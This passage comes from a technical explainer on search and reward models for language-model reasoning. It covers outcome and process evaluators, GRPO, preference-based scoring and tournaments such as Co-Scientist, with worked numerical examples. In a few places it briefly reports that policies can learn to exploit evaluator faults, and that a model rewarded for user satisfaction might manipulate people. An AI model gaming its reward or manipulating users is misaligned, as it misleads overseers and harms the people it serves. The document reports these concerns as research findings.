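| Game of 24 | ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

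In a separate test on GSM8K, removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, while removing the noise lowered it by only 1.7. ReSCALE clearly avoids the decline on GSM8K. The evidence that it keeps improving there is weaker. The last increase is only half a point, which is less than the variation between settings, and the accuracy of its best single setting fell from 60.2% to 59.7%. Ugadiarov and colleagues also score finished attempts with an "environment reward" and don't say whether it comes from the answer key. If it does, the search used information that wouldn't be available on a new problem.

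ReSCALE searches with a fixed value network, which the DeepSeek researchers had already accepted can work, so it doesn't address their main objection. Training methods address it more directly. *DeepSearch* puts tree search inside the training loop for problems with checkable answers, and Wei and colleagues list several systems, including rStar-Math, that train repeatedly on the results of their own searches. These methods mostly rely on tasks where a checker can determine which attempts succeeded.

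### Whether search helps with open-ended writing

Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a program can reliably check finished attempts, as in mathematics and programming. They report typical gains there of 10–40% over greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. For open-ended writing, they say search usually brings only "marginal improvements over strong decoding baselines". They also advise against search when problems are easy or when the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness.

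The two halves of the main conclusion use different baselines. Greedy decoding produces one attempt, so almost any method that makes many attempts has an advantage over it. On GSM8K, RAP's lead was 19 points over a single chain of thought but only 2 over a majority vote. If Wei and colleagues had used a strong baseline for both kinds of task, the contrast might have been smaller, but it wouldn't always disappear. On Game of 24, ReSCALE reached 83%, while best-of-32 with the same value network and a similar number of tokens reached 54%.

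Wei and colleagues cite no study for their claim about open-ended writing, and one experiment is evidence against it. Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for four-paragraph passages in which each paragraph ended with a given, unrelated sentence. Their search sampled five plans, had GPT-4 vote for the best, then did the same with five passages based on that plan. Some of the researchers compared the results with ordinary plan-then-write passages, without knowing which was which. They judged the passage from the search more coherent in 41 cases, the ordinary passage more coherent in 21, and the two similar in 38.

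This is a real improvement over a single attempt, but the search did not beat a stronger baseline. When GPT-4 repeatedly revised one passage, the passage's coherence, as rated by GPT-4, rose from 6.19 to 7.67 out of 10, slightly above the 7.56 for the search. The search was also very shallow, with only one intermediate step. There is good evidence that search can help a lot on some checkable tasks. The claim that it adds little to open-ended writing is plausible, because no rule corrects the evaluator at the end of a line of reasoning, but it is largely untested. It is also hard to test, because without such a rule researchers need human or model judgements to measure the improvement.

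### One long chain of thought

The main alternative is to train the model to search within a single text. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 write very long chains of thought in which they try an approach, check it, abandon it and start another. No separate program stores the branches or chooses between them. The abandoned work stays in the text, so the model can draw on its failed attempts in later steps, much as LATS draws on its notes.

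The model also has no visit counts to keep it from repeating itself. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested R1 on a game in which players discover new elements by combining old ones. R1 came close to human performance, but it made more failed attempts at new combinations than people or o1 did, without finding more that worked. This was a quick test of one early model, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

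The training behind these chains can be simple. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes how R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, received rewards for accuracy and format. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

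Scoring attempts by their final answers rewards useful backtracking without anyone having to identify it. If an attempt makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole sequence, including the correction. But if all 16 attempts at a question fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question. Kambhampati, a researcher quoted in Science News, similarly says that training can make the right answer the most probable one if it is already among the base model's 15 or so most probable answers.

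A long chain of thought therefore removes the need to define steps or train an evaluator to score them, but training still needs a score for the finished attempt. DeepSeek's researchers used fixed rules to score R1-Zero's attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that they avoided a learned evaluator because they found that large-scale training could exploit it. Where no such rules exist, developers still need a learned evaluator, and training will reward the policy for exploiting its errors.

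## Evaluators trained on final answers and on single steps

An outcome evaluator, or outcome reward model (ORM), scores a finished attempt, and a process evaluator, or process reward model (PRM), scores its separate steps. A step's score can mean several things, and the training labels determine which of them the evaluator learns.

### Four things a score can mean

Suppose a model has to multiply 98 by 102 without a calculator. The outcome is whether the finished attempt gives the right answer, 9,996. A step is valid if it is correct given what comes before it. The value of an unfinished attempt is the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. A step's progress is the value after the step minus the value before it, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage.

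If 4 of 16 rollouts from the bare question reach 9,996, the estimated value at that point is 0.25. This table gives invented results for four possible first steps, again with 16 rollouts each:

| First step | Valid? | Successes | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 × 102 = (100 − 2)(100 + 2) | Yes | 12 | 0.75 | +0.50 |
| "We need the product of 98 and 102." | Yes | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 98 × 102 is the sum of 102 copies of 98 | Yes | 1 | 0.0625 | −0.1875 |
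| 98 × 102 = 98 × 100 + 98 × 3 | No | 2 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

Rewriting the product as (100 − 2)(100 + 2) raises the value from 0.25 to 0.75. Turning it into a long sum is just as valid but lowers the value, because this policy usually makes a mistake in the addition. The step that multiplies by 3 instead of 2 is wrong, but two rollouts correct the error and reach the right answer, so the policy succeeds slightly more often from there than from the valid long sum.

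Some invalid steps don't stop a model from reaching the correct answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model works out that someone uses 6 face masks a day, states that "there are 2 days in a day", and correctly answers that he uses 12 every two days.

Value and progress depend on the policy, as in a game, but validity doesn't. Estimates of value and progress are also noisy. With 16 rollouts, a value of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.11. The progress of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.15, because it is the difference between two estimates.

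### Learning from final answers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and a recipe for outcome evaluators that later work built on:

1. Train a language model on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions. Stop after two passes through the data, because its solutions become less varied after that.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem. Label a solution 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.
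3. Train a second model to predict these labels.

To answer a new problem, the program uses best-of-n with 100 solutions.

The evaluator gives a score r after every token t, and training reduces the squared error

L = Σₜ (rₜ − y)²

where y is the label of the whole solution. Every token gets the same label, much as every position in one of AlphaZero's games gets the same result. This makes the evaluator learn values. If 16 sampled solutions begin with the same words and 4 of them end correctly, the score after those words that minimises the loss is 0.25. So an outcome evaluator of this kind can also score unfinished attempts, although it never sees a label for a step. Cobbe and colleagues also tried scoring only after the last token. That version learned faster at first but soon started to memorise its training data, and it ended up less accurate.

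With this method, a model of 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered each question once. The smaller model's accuracy rose as the evaluator ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger sample eventually includes wrong solutions that the evaluator ranks highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions helped. The best number of votes was 3 to 5 when the evaluator ranked 100 solutions, and about 30 when it ranked 3,200.

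The labels contain errors from several sources. Some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning but still get the label 1. The answer key can also be wrong. When workers re-solved a sample of GSM8K problems, they disagreed on 1.7% of them. Even with a correct key, deciding whether two answers match can require judgement. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π may count as equal in one question but not in another.

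### Asking people to mark the steps

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process labels. Annotators saw a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained false information or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Every step before the marked one got the label "correct", and the marked step and everything after it got "incorrect". Each label therefore describes the whole solution so far, not just the latest step. Removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems eliminated about 20% of the data and left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

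They then sampled 96 solutions per test problem from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions, and chose among them in three ways. The reasoning error in the table is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

| Method of choosing | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome evaluator | 14.8% | 4.4% |
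| Process evaluator | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both evaluators were much better than voting, but the difference between them is too small to mean much. When both annotators had to report a mistake, the reasoning error was 0.6% for the outcome evaluator and 0.5% for the process evaluator. When one report was enough, the figures were 8.3% and 6.5%. The two models were also closely related, because the process evaluator started from the outcome evaluator's parameters. The researchers had too few step labels to train it from scratch.

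The outcome evaluator had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because no evaluator can predict a mistake later in the solution. But Uesato and colleagues found a similar result when they looked only at the last step. They suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for the model than working out the answer.

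A model that learned directly from the answer key, without imitating worked solutions, had a reasoning error of 12.4%. Using the outcome evaluator's scores as the reward instead lowered the reasoning error to 5.5%. The learned evaluator gave a better reward than the exact check it was imitating, because the exact check ignores the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to the right answer. If a model that advises people is rewarded for their reported satisfaction, it could raise its reward by manipulating them, so an evaluator trained on that outcome might learn to favour manipulation.

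In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two kinds of label on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and found a clear advantage for process labels. Their process evaluator solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. They also released its training data, PRM800K. According to *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), it has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, about 80 times as many labels as Uesato and colleagues had. Solution length probably matters too. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step nine, an outcome label counts against eight valid steps, while a process label shows where the error is.

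### Replacing the annotators with rollouts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, avoided the cost of human labels by defining a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. For each step, a model called the completer finishes the solution N times, and a program checks the answers against the key. The soft label is the share that are correct, which is an estimate of the value. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is correct and 0 otherwise. The evaluator trains on these labels with the cross-entropy loss

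L = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the label of step i and rᵢ is the evaluator's score for it. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the label is 1 and 2.30 if the label is 0.

Hard labels can mark a false step as correct, and extra rollouts make this more likely. In the multiplication example, all four steps would get a hard label of 1, including the false one. If the completer recovers from a false step one time in eight, the step has a 41% chance of a wrong label with 4 rollouts and an 88% chance with 16. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts and became less accurate with more, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. They still trained on hard labels, with 8 rollouts, because these were easier to use and the resulting evaluators performed about equally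 well.

Rollout labels also depend on the completer's ability. If the completer can't solve a problem at all, every step gets a 0, however good it is. Labels from a completer that had not trained on the test questions were much worse.

Wang and colleagues scored a whole solution by its lowest step score. This can help, as it did with a question that asked for the 13th term of a sequence starting at 18. The correct answer was −18. The outcome evaluator gave a wrong solution 0.84 and a correct one 0.73. The wrong solution had added six eighteens and got 90. The process evaluator's score fell to 0.53 at that step and to 0.38 later.

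The average gains were smaller. Selecting from 256 LLaMA2-70B solutions per problem with the process evaluator gave 44.5% accuracy on MATH, compared with 40.4% for the outcome evaluator and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the figures were 93.2%, 91.8% and 88.0%. As a reward in training, the process evaluator raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for the outcome evaluator. But ranking the trained model's solutions with the process evaluator gave 41.1%, slightly worse than majority voting at 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the evaluator was no longer good enough for the stronger model.

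Their evaluator also did better on MATH than one trained on PRM800K, but this doesn't show that rollout labels are more accurate than human ones. There were four times as many rollout labels, and they were for solutions from the same kind of model that the evaluator was tested on, whereas the solutions in PRM800K came from GPT-4.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, took the labels from tree search instead of separate rollouts. Their search gives a finished solution +1 or −1 according to the answer key, and averages these results back up the tree as AlphaGo Zero does. The average at each step becomes its label. One model serves as both policy and value function, and trains to reduce

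L = −log π(x⁺ | q) + β Σ (V(s) − Ṽ(s))²

where x⁺ is a correct solution to question q, Ṽ(s) is the search's average for state s, and β sets the weight of the value term, which covers both correct and incorrect solutions. After three rounds, and using 15,000 questions with final answers but no worked solutions, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 33.2% to 53.6% on MATH without any search at test time. With a beam search guided by its value function, it reached 66.3%.

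Chen and colleagues used a version of the loop that DeepSeek's researchers could not get to keep improving. It worked for a few rounds, and Chen and colleagues stopped when the gains between rounds became small. How much the value function contributed is harder to judge. A beam search that samples five candidates per step and keeps one got 62.8%, only a point better than a majority vote over five solutions. The higher figure came from a wider beam. The value function also scored one group of wrong solutions close to +1.

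### Scoring the change instead of the position

Ranking partial attempts by value can favour a bad step that started from a good position. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give an example in which one step lowers the probability of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. Suppose the harmful step takes its attempt from 0.60 to 0.55, and the helpful one takes its attempt from 0.30 to 0.50. A search with room for only one of them will keep the harmful step if it ranks by value. Setlur and colleagues therefore add a term for progress:

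A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

Here V is the value of state s, Q is the value after taking step a, and μ is the prover, the policy that produces the rollouts. The total score of a step is Q^π + αA^μ, where π is the policy being improved and α sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to be a different policy from π. Standard training methods already compare each step's result with the average from the same state, so using π to measure progress gives the same update as rewarding the outcome alone. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it succeeds from almost any state, and a very weak one fails from every state. In both cases, every step scores about 0.

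One way to get a suitable prover is to give π several tries. Suppose a step raises π's chance of success from 2% to 10%, which is progress of 0.08. For a prover that makes 8 attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any, the same step raises the chance of success from 15% to 57%, which is progress of 0.42. With 200 attempts, the chance rises from 98% to almost 100%, so progress is only 0.02. In their experiments, Setlur and colleagues also found that a moderate number of attempts worked best, and that a prover weaker than π can help improve π.

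Until then, automatically labelled process evaluators had improved on outcome evaluators by only 1–2% when used as rewards. On Google's Gemma 2 models, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% and needed a fifth to a sixth as many training samples. In search, the gain was more than 8%, but this comparison changed both the evaluator and the search method, because the progress evaluator guided a beam search while the outcome evaluator only ranked complete solutions. Setlur and colleagues still needed the answer key to determine which rollouts succeeded. Small amounts of progress also take many rollouts to measure. For values near 0.25, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 150 rollouts before the step and 150 after it.

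### Inferring step scores from good solutions

*AIRL-S* (2025) removes the step labels. It uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour. A discriminator learns to distinguish steps in the reference solutions from steps written by the policy. If a step has probability 0.6 in the reference solutions and 0.2 under the policy, a perfect discriminator gives it a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% chance of coming from the references. The step's reward is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. The policy trains to increase its reward, the discriminator trains on the policy's new steps, and the process repeats.

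*AIRL-S* combines this with GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, and also uses the resulting evaluator to guide search. Across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the trained policy improved on the base model by an average of 9%. Since ordinary training on final answers would also have improved the base model, this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of the inferred step scores. Instead of step labels, the method requires a supply of good worked solutions.

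*BioPRM* (2026) notes that outcome labels alone can also produce step scores if the evaluator has the right form. One such evaluator scores an attempt by the ratio of its probability under a trained model to its probability under a reference model. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over tokens, so the sum over a step's tokens can serve as that step's score.

### What has changed since 2025

More recent work has mostly kept these definitions and looked for better labels. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* found that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labels. In the paper's tests, an evaluator trained on 460,000 step labels from 7,500 PRM800K problems scored 0.575, while one trained on 100,000 labels from 100,000 different problems scored 0.673. By the paper's estimation method, producing rollout labels for 860,000 solutions, with about 9 steps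 each and 8 rollouts per step, takes roughly 19 billion tokens.

Many newer process evaluators write a critique before they label a step. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits GenPRM (2025) with introducing this approach. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), RL Tango trains an evaluator of this type using only final-outcome rewards. *LeanPRM* itself uses step labels from Lean to train a model that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses human labels, combining a fifth of the human-labeled PRM800K dataset with a larger set of outcome labels.

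Process evaluators have a mixed reputation when used to train policies. *VeriGate* (2026) and DeepSeek's researchers both warn that a policy can learn to exploit the evaluator's faults.

### Doing without the answer key

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes between needing a reference answer in use and needing one in training. None of these evaluators needs the key to score a new attempt, but nearly all of them needed it, or something close to it, to learn:

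| Source of labels | What the evaluator predicts | What training requires |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Outcome, and value at each token | Answer key |
| Human marking | Whether the steps so far are valid | Annotators, who in the GSM8K study also had a reference solution |
| Rollouts or tree search | Value | Answer key |
| Rollouts by a prover | Progress | Answer key |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Resemblance to good solutions | Worked solutions |
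| Lean | Whether a formal version of the step is valid | A faithful translation |

One option is to train an evaluator on problems that have an answer key and hope that its judgement carries over to problems that don't. Wang and colleagues tested their evaluators on a Hungarian school-leaving exam that was not in the training data, and the process evaluator scored 9 points higher out of 100 than the outcome evaluator. However, the exam had only 33 questions and only tested transfer from one kind of mathematics to another. *PRO-Step* notes that most research on process evaluators still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct.

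A judge can also replace the answer key in rollouts. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct endings and 10% of wrong ones, at random. A state with a true value of 0.25 then appears to have a value of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and one with a true value of 0.75 appears to have a value of 0.70. The measured progress between them is 0.40 instead of 0.50, but the better state still ranks higher. As in tree search, averaging doesn't remove errors that all go in the same direction. If a false but confident claim leads the judge to accept every rollout, the state after that claim appears to have a value of 1.

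Step scores are most valid when each step can be checked against something. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) treats the statements in a doctor's note as steps. In one example, the evaluator gives a score of 0.0067 to an invented plan to prescribe ibuprofen. Scoring a statement this way doesn't require rollouts, because the statement is either faithful to the consultation or not. But the same note left out an MRI scan, and an omission doesn't appear in any single step, so the evaluator needs a separate score for completeness. For AI agents that act in the world, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of one action is often unclear, and developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. They can't do this for a research direction, because nobody can score its outcome.

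*Detection Is Not Enough* also uses a consistency test that needs no labels. The test, borrowed from software testing, checks whether related inputs give suitably related outputs. For example, if every price in a shopping problem doubles, the bill should double. A method that fails this test is wrong, but a wrong method can still pass. A solution that leaves out one of the items, for instance, will still double its answer.

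### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some tasks have a reference answer but no reliable way to compare other answers with it. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents VeriFree, which avoids the comparison. The policy writes its reasoning z for question x. The program then inserts the reference answer y* and measures the probability that the policy gives it:

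R = π(y* | x, z)

Suppose that after some line of reasoning the policy answers 9,996 with probability 0.7. An exact matcher would give a reward of 1 in 70% of samples and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.7. VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. If only one text counts as correct, the two rewards are equal on average, and VeriFree's doesn't vary with the luck of the final sample. Training follows the gradient

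E[R × (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y* | x, z))]

The first term raises the probability of reasoning that leads towards the reference answer. The second trains the policy to write that answer, with more weight when the reasoning supports it.

The equality fails when an answer has several correct wordings. If one line of reasoning leads the policy to give 60% of its probability to "1/2", 30% to "0.5" and 10% to wrong answers, the policy is right 90% of the time, but its reward is only 0.3 when the reference is "0.5". Another line of reasoning that leads to "0.5" half the time and to a wrong answer otherwise would get 0.5, so training would favour the worse reasoning. Gupta and Joshi note that VeriFree in effect replaces the false acceptances of a model-based checker with the false rejections of exact matching, and that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly.

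Long answers make the problem worse, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Four tokens with probability 0.9 each give a product of 0.66. If one of them instead has probability 0.1 because the policy gives a synonym a higher probability, the product drops to 0.07. RLPR, a related method, uses the mean of the token probabilities, which drops only from 0.9 to 0.7. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions this reward had an ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model-based checker and 0.61 for a rule-based one. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

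Averaging reduces the penalty for different wording, but correct paraphrases still score too low. It can also hide an important error. In "The patient should not take ibuprofen", the word "not" counts no more in the average than "the", although omitting it reverses the advice. For medical advice or an informal proof, there may be dozens of good answers with different structures. The reward is highest for the one most similar to the reference answer in the data, and an answer better than the reference gets no credit for being better.

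## Evaluators trained on comparisons

Someone who can't write a reference answer, or even state the goal, can often still say which of two attempts is better. A researcher may have no definition of a promising project but can read two proposals and choose one to fund. Marking proposals one at a time requires a fixed standard, whereas in a comparison each proposal is judged against the other. If one reviewer gives three proposals 8, 7 and 5 and another gives them 5, 4 and 2, the reviewers disagree about every mark but rank the proposals in the same order. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which compares AI judges with panels of human reviewers, treats giving accurate marks and ranking proposals correctly as separate abilities.

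### From preferences to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It gives each attempt i a score sᵢ and assumes that the probability of a reader preferring i to j is

P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, gives 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75%, or odds of three to one. Elo ratings use the same formula with a different unit, in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one, so a difference of ln 3 is about 191 Elo points.

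This model underlies the standard reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that developers first used to turn language models into helpful assistants:

1. Sample two responses to the same prompt, and ask a person which is better.
2. Take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number r.
3. Train it on many such pairs to reduce the loss below.
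4. Use r as the reward when training the policy.

L = −ln P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the person preferred and y⁻ the other one. If the model scores y⁺ higher by ln 3, the loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. If it scores y⁻ higher by ln 3, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. When people prefer one response 75% of the time, a difference of ln 3 gives the lowest average loss, 0.56. A difference of 3 would raise the average loss to 0.80, because the model would be overconfident.

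Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces r with β ln(π/π₀), where π and π₀ are the probabilities the policy assigns to the response now and before training, and β is a constant. Liu and colleagues therefore describe DPO as producing an implicit reward model.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

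The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons can't fix the zero point. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 for three answers to a medical question predict the same preferences as −96, −97 and −99. Since people normally compare responses to the same prompt, the zero point could also differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect best-of-n, or GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But the comparisons don't justify a rule such as "show the patient any answer that scores above 3".

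Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-generated research proposals from 105 computer scientists, who could answer "A wins", "B wins", "Tie" or "Both bad". To fit a Bradley–Terry model, the researchers counted both "Tie" and "Both bad" as draws, so two excellent proposals and two worthless ones had the same effect on the main leaderboard. They modelled "Both bad" separately only as a check.

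### One scale and no cycles

The model represents each attempt with a single number, which may not capture everything that matters about it. In an invented example, readers are evenly split between two very different proposals, X on cancer drugs and Y on batteries. Someone then corrects a small error in X to make X+. 95% of readers prefer X+ to X, but only 52% prefer X+ to Y.

No set of scores can reproduce these results. Readers were evenly split between X and Y, so the two should have the same score, but then X+ should beat Y 95% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that X+ beats X 80% of the time and Y 67% of the time. X's score is well below Y's, so X is predicted to beat Y only 35% of the time.

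Preferences can also form a cycle, even when every reviewer is consistent. Suppose one reviewer ranks three research directions A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three reviewers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three directions the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. In a knockout tournament decided by majority vote, the order of the matches determines the winner. C wins if A meets B first, and A wins if B meets C first.

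In *Ideation Arena*, one scale seems to describe average preferences fairly well. The correlations between the systems' ratings for novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality were all above 0.95. However, each expert gave all five verdicts on a pair together, so a good overall impression may have influenced the rest. The leaderboard hardly changed when Chen and colleagues used only half of the experts, but single verdicts were much less reliable. Agreement between experts on overall quality was 56.8%, counting ties as half votes, although Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, was a more respectable 0.61. Each system's rating averaged out this noise over roughly 500 comparisons, but an evaluator used in search has to judge individual attempts.

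### Preferred and correct

A score learned from comparisons reflects how consistently people prefer one attempt to another, which can differ from how much better it is. Suppose 95% of readers prefer a proof with a spelling mistake corrected. The corrected proof then scores higher by ln 19, or 2.94. Now suppose another correction fixes a fatal error that only one reader in five notices, and the others choose at random. Then 60% prefer the corrected proof, and the score difference is only 0.41. Collecting more comparisons from the same readers would make both estimates more precise, but it wouldn't increase the score difference for fixing the fatal error.

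Length is one feature that can influence preferences in this way. When two systems in *Ideation Arena* had overall ratings within 100 points of each other, experts preferred the longer proposal in 52.8–58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion. The higher figure is equivalent to 61 Elo points. Adjusting for length changed the leaderboard noticeably, with rank correlations of 0.75–0.88 between the adjusted and original versions. Some of this preference may be justified, because a longer proposal can include experimental details that make it better, and overall ratings were closely related to ratings for specificity. But the experts judged proposals that nobody had carried out, so we can't tell from their preferences how much of the extra detail was useful.

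A reward model can learn any such preference along with the useful ones. Liu and colleagues describe a benchmark, RM-Bench, that tests whether reward models detect small errors and whether style affects their scores. They also report that the accuracy of most reward models can drop significantly when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. A model that judged only correctness would not be sensitive to format. One remedy for length bias, CoLD, subtracts an explicit penalty for length and trains a second model to estimate the remaining bias. This requires knowing about the bias in advance, and too large a penalty will lower the scores of answers that include necessary detail.

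### Tournaments among hypotheses

Comparisons can also guide a search without a trained reward model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that uses them to search for scientific hypotheses. A scientist states a research goal, and copies of Google's Gemini model with different prompts propose hypotheses, review them using web searches, and compare them in pairs. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. To choose between top-ranked hypotheses, the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns. It compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn.

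After a match, the standard Elo rule adds K × (result − expected result) to each rating, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Suppose K is 32 and a new hypothesis rated 1200 beats one rated 1391. The winner's expected result was 0.25, so it gains 24 points and the loser drops 24. The system then refines or combines the leading hypotheses. The new versions compete against the old ones instead of replacing them, so a bad revision can't destroy a good hypothesis. The system also uses another prompt to summarise recurring criticisms and adds the summary to the prompts for later rounds.

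Over 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system used more computation, with no sign of levelling off. This shows that Gemini ranked the later hypotheses above the earlier ones, but not that they were better. Gottweis and colleagues note that the rating is not based on independent ground truth.

They tested it on GPQA diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the ratings are informative about correctness, at least when the answer is already known to science. The system's separate reviews of correctness were less informative. In a test with a smaller Gemini model, their ROC-AUC on GPQA was 0.65 (0.5 is chance), even with web search. Web search made a much bigger difference when judging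 novelty. The reviewer gave ideas from published papers an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without it and 2.38 with it.

The evidence from human experts is weak. Biomedical experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals the experts had written, without knowing which system produced which output. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36. But the average across all four systems is 2.5 if there are no ties, and with only 11 goals, a difference of 0.14 could easily be chance.

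Laboratory tests provide firmer evidence about particular hypotheses. Oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. Experts then picked three more from a list of drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. One of these, KIRA6, halved the growth of one leukaemia line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-cancerous control cells. However, two other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was less toxic to them than to the control cells.

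Four successes out of eight is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the ranking, because experts chose which drugs to test and didn't test any low-ranked ones for comparison. Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that tests in biomedicine are slow and costly, which makes a good ranking valuable but also expensive to check.

Independent tests of the ranking are hard to find. According to Galileo's *Ecco Co-Scientist, il “torneo” per scienziati (artificiali) di Google*, a group at the University of Edinburgh used the system to study why a liver drug helps only some patients, then tested a single hypothesis experimentally and confirmed it. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses from a different system, KOSMOS, against radiation biology data and reported one success, one failure and one ambiguous result.

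### Ranking attempts that earn the same reward

Tournaments can be useful even when a checker exists. GRPO and similar methods get no training signal from a group of attempts that are all correct or all incorrect. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the checker's rewards for mixed groups and sends the other groups to a tournament. A language model judge receives the problem, the correct answer and two reasoning traces (the written solutions), then picks the better trace or declares a tie.

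Comparing every pair in a group of eight traces takes 28 matches. The live version of Reasoning Arena takes at most 18, because it compares each new trace with at most three anchors: the current best, median and worst of the finished traces. The second trace has one possible opponent, the third has two, and the remaining five have three each. The program randomises the order in which the judge sees the traces, because judges often favour one position.

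Traces then face different opponents, so their win rates aren't comparable. A trace that has beaten only the worst anchor deserves less credit than one that has beaten only the best. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each trace's opponents. They add half the sum of the squared scores to the loss as a penalty, because otherwise a trace that won all its matches would get an infinite score. If two traces play a single match and the judge's verdict counts as a certain win, the penalised scores give the winner about a 74% chance of winning a rematch. The program then rescales the scores so that the best trace in the group gets a reward of 1 and the worst gets 0.

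The researchers trained Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, in several ways and averaged its scores on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

| Reward in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Checker only | 46.3 |
| Tournament for every group | 51.6 |
| Checker, with separate marks from a judge for uniform groups | 51.3 |
| Checker, with a full tournament for uniform groups | 53.5 |
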